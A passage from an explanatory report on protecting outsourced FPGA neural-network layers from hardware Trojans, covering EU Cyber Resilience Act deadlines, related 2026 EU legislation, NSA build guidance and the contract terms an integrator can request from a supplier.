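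A dormant Trojan found during acceptance tests probably would not trigger these deadlines, but evidence that someone had used one in a customer's device probably would. The integrator would then have little time to investigate. An equivalence check on a tampered design can take longer than the first deadlines allow, but analysing saved inputs and outputs from the device would be much quicker.

The main obligations of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's July 2026 publication *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The non-binding guidance explains the reporting and risk assessment rules with 67 examples and pays particular attention to small firms. A device being designed now may still be on sale when the main obligations begin, so contracts for its outsourced layers should already take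 them into account.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

New EU legislation from these two years does not appear to have changed the Cyber Resilience Act's due-diligence duty or its December 2027 date. The regulation that describes the product classes does not amend the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 supplementing Cyber Resilience Act*, another regulation sets out when security grounds justify delaying the distribution of a notification.

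The EU also amended its AI Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists three amended laws, which do not include the Cyber Resilience Act. However, Digital Policy Alert records a new provision on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, in effect since 2 August. This provision could matter to an integrator whose device is subject to both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

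In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, a separate law, with a framework for supply-chain risks in critical sectors. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) reports that companies could use voluntary certification to show that they comply with EU law. The proposal would also require European mobile phone networks to reduce the risk from high-risk suppliers outside the EU. Whether it would affect a small firm that designs neural network layers depends on which sectors and products the final framework covers.

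### Terms to ask for in a contract

The NSA's guidance supports several useful contract terms. Other terms are inferences from how the defences work or from the deadlines in the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Term | What it allows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Readable source code | Reviewing the layer and building the bitstream in-house | NSA recommendation |
| An unencrypted netlist, if the supplier refuses to provide source code | Simulation, inspection, and placement and routing in-house | Inference; does not meet the NSA's rule |
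| Build scripts, tool settings and exact tool versions | Rebuilding the same bitstream | The NSA tells programs to keep these; requiring them from the supplier is an inference |
| A signed hash with every delivery | Detecting changes made in transit | NSA recommendation |
| An unencrypted, uncompressed bitstream | Comparing two builds and checking the file's addresses | NSA recommendation for comparing builds; otherwise an inference |
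| Raw sums at the layer boundary, in an agreed number format | Freivalds' check and exact comparison with the reference model | Inference |
| The right to inspect, including converting the bitstream to a netlist | Inspection without breaching the licence | The NSA requires reviewers to secure the rights they need; the wording is an inference |
| Notice of every change | A new review before an update reaches customers | Inference from the NSA's rule on new versions |
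| Technical help within 24 hours of a suspected attack | Meeting the reporting deadlines | Inference from the Cyber Resilience Act |

The NSA gives detailed instructions for reproducible builds. Two administrators separately obtain and install the same version of the design tool on different computers. Both builds use the same source code, scripts and settings, and the resulting files should match except for header details such as creation time. An integrator with the source code can do this itself. A match shows that neither copy of the tool alone changed the design, but a Trojan in the source code would appear in both files.

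The right to inspect needs careful wording because a standard licence may forbid reverse engineering, and the chip maker's software licence may contain restrictions that the supplier cannot waive. The integrator should check both licences before converting a bitstream to a netlist.

Tool versions and hashes take the supplier almost no effort to provide. Raw sums may require changes to the circuit, so the integrator should ask for them before design work starts. Source code is the hardest to get because the supplier risks the integrator copying the design or giving it to a competitor. As a compromise, the integrator could hire a specialist to read the code at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement and build the bitstream there on the integrator's own computer. This should be compatible with the NSA's rule that the buyer carries out or oversees the review.

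A supplier that refuses all inspection may be protecting its designs. The integrator would then have to rely on acceptance tests and checks while the device runs, so it should insist on the raw sums.
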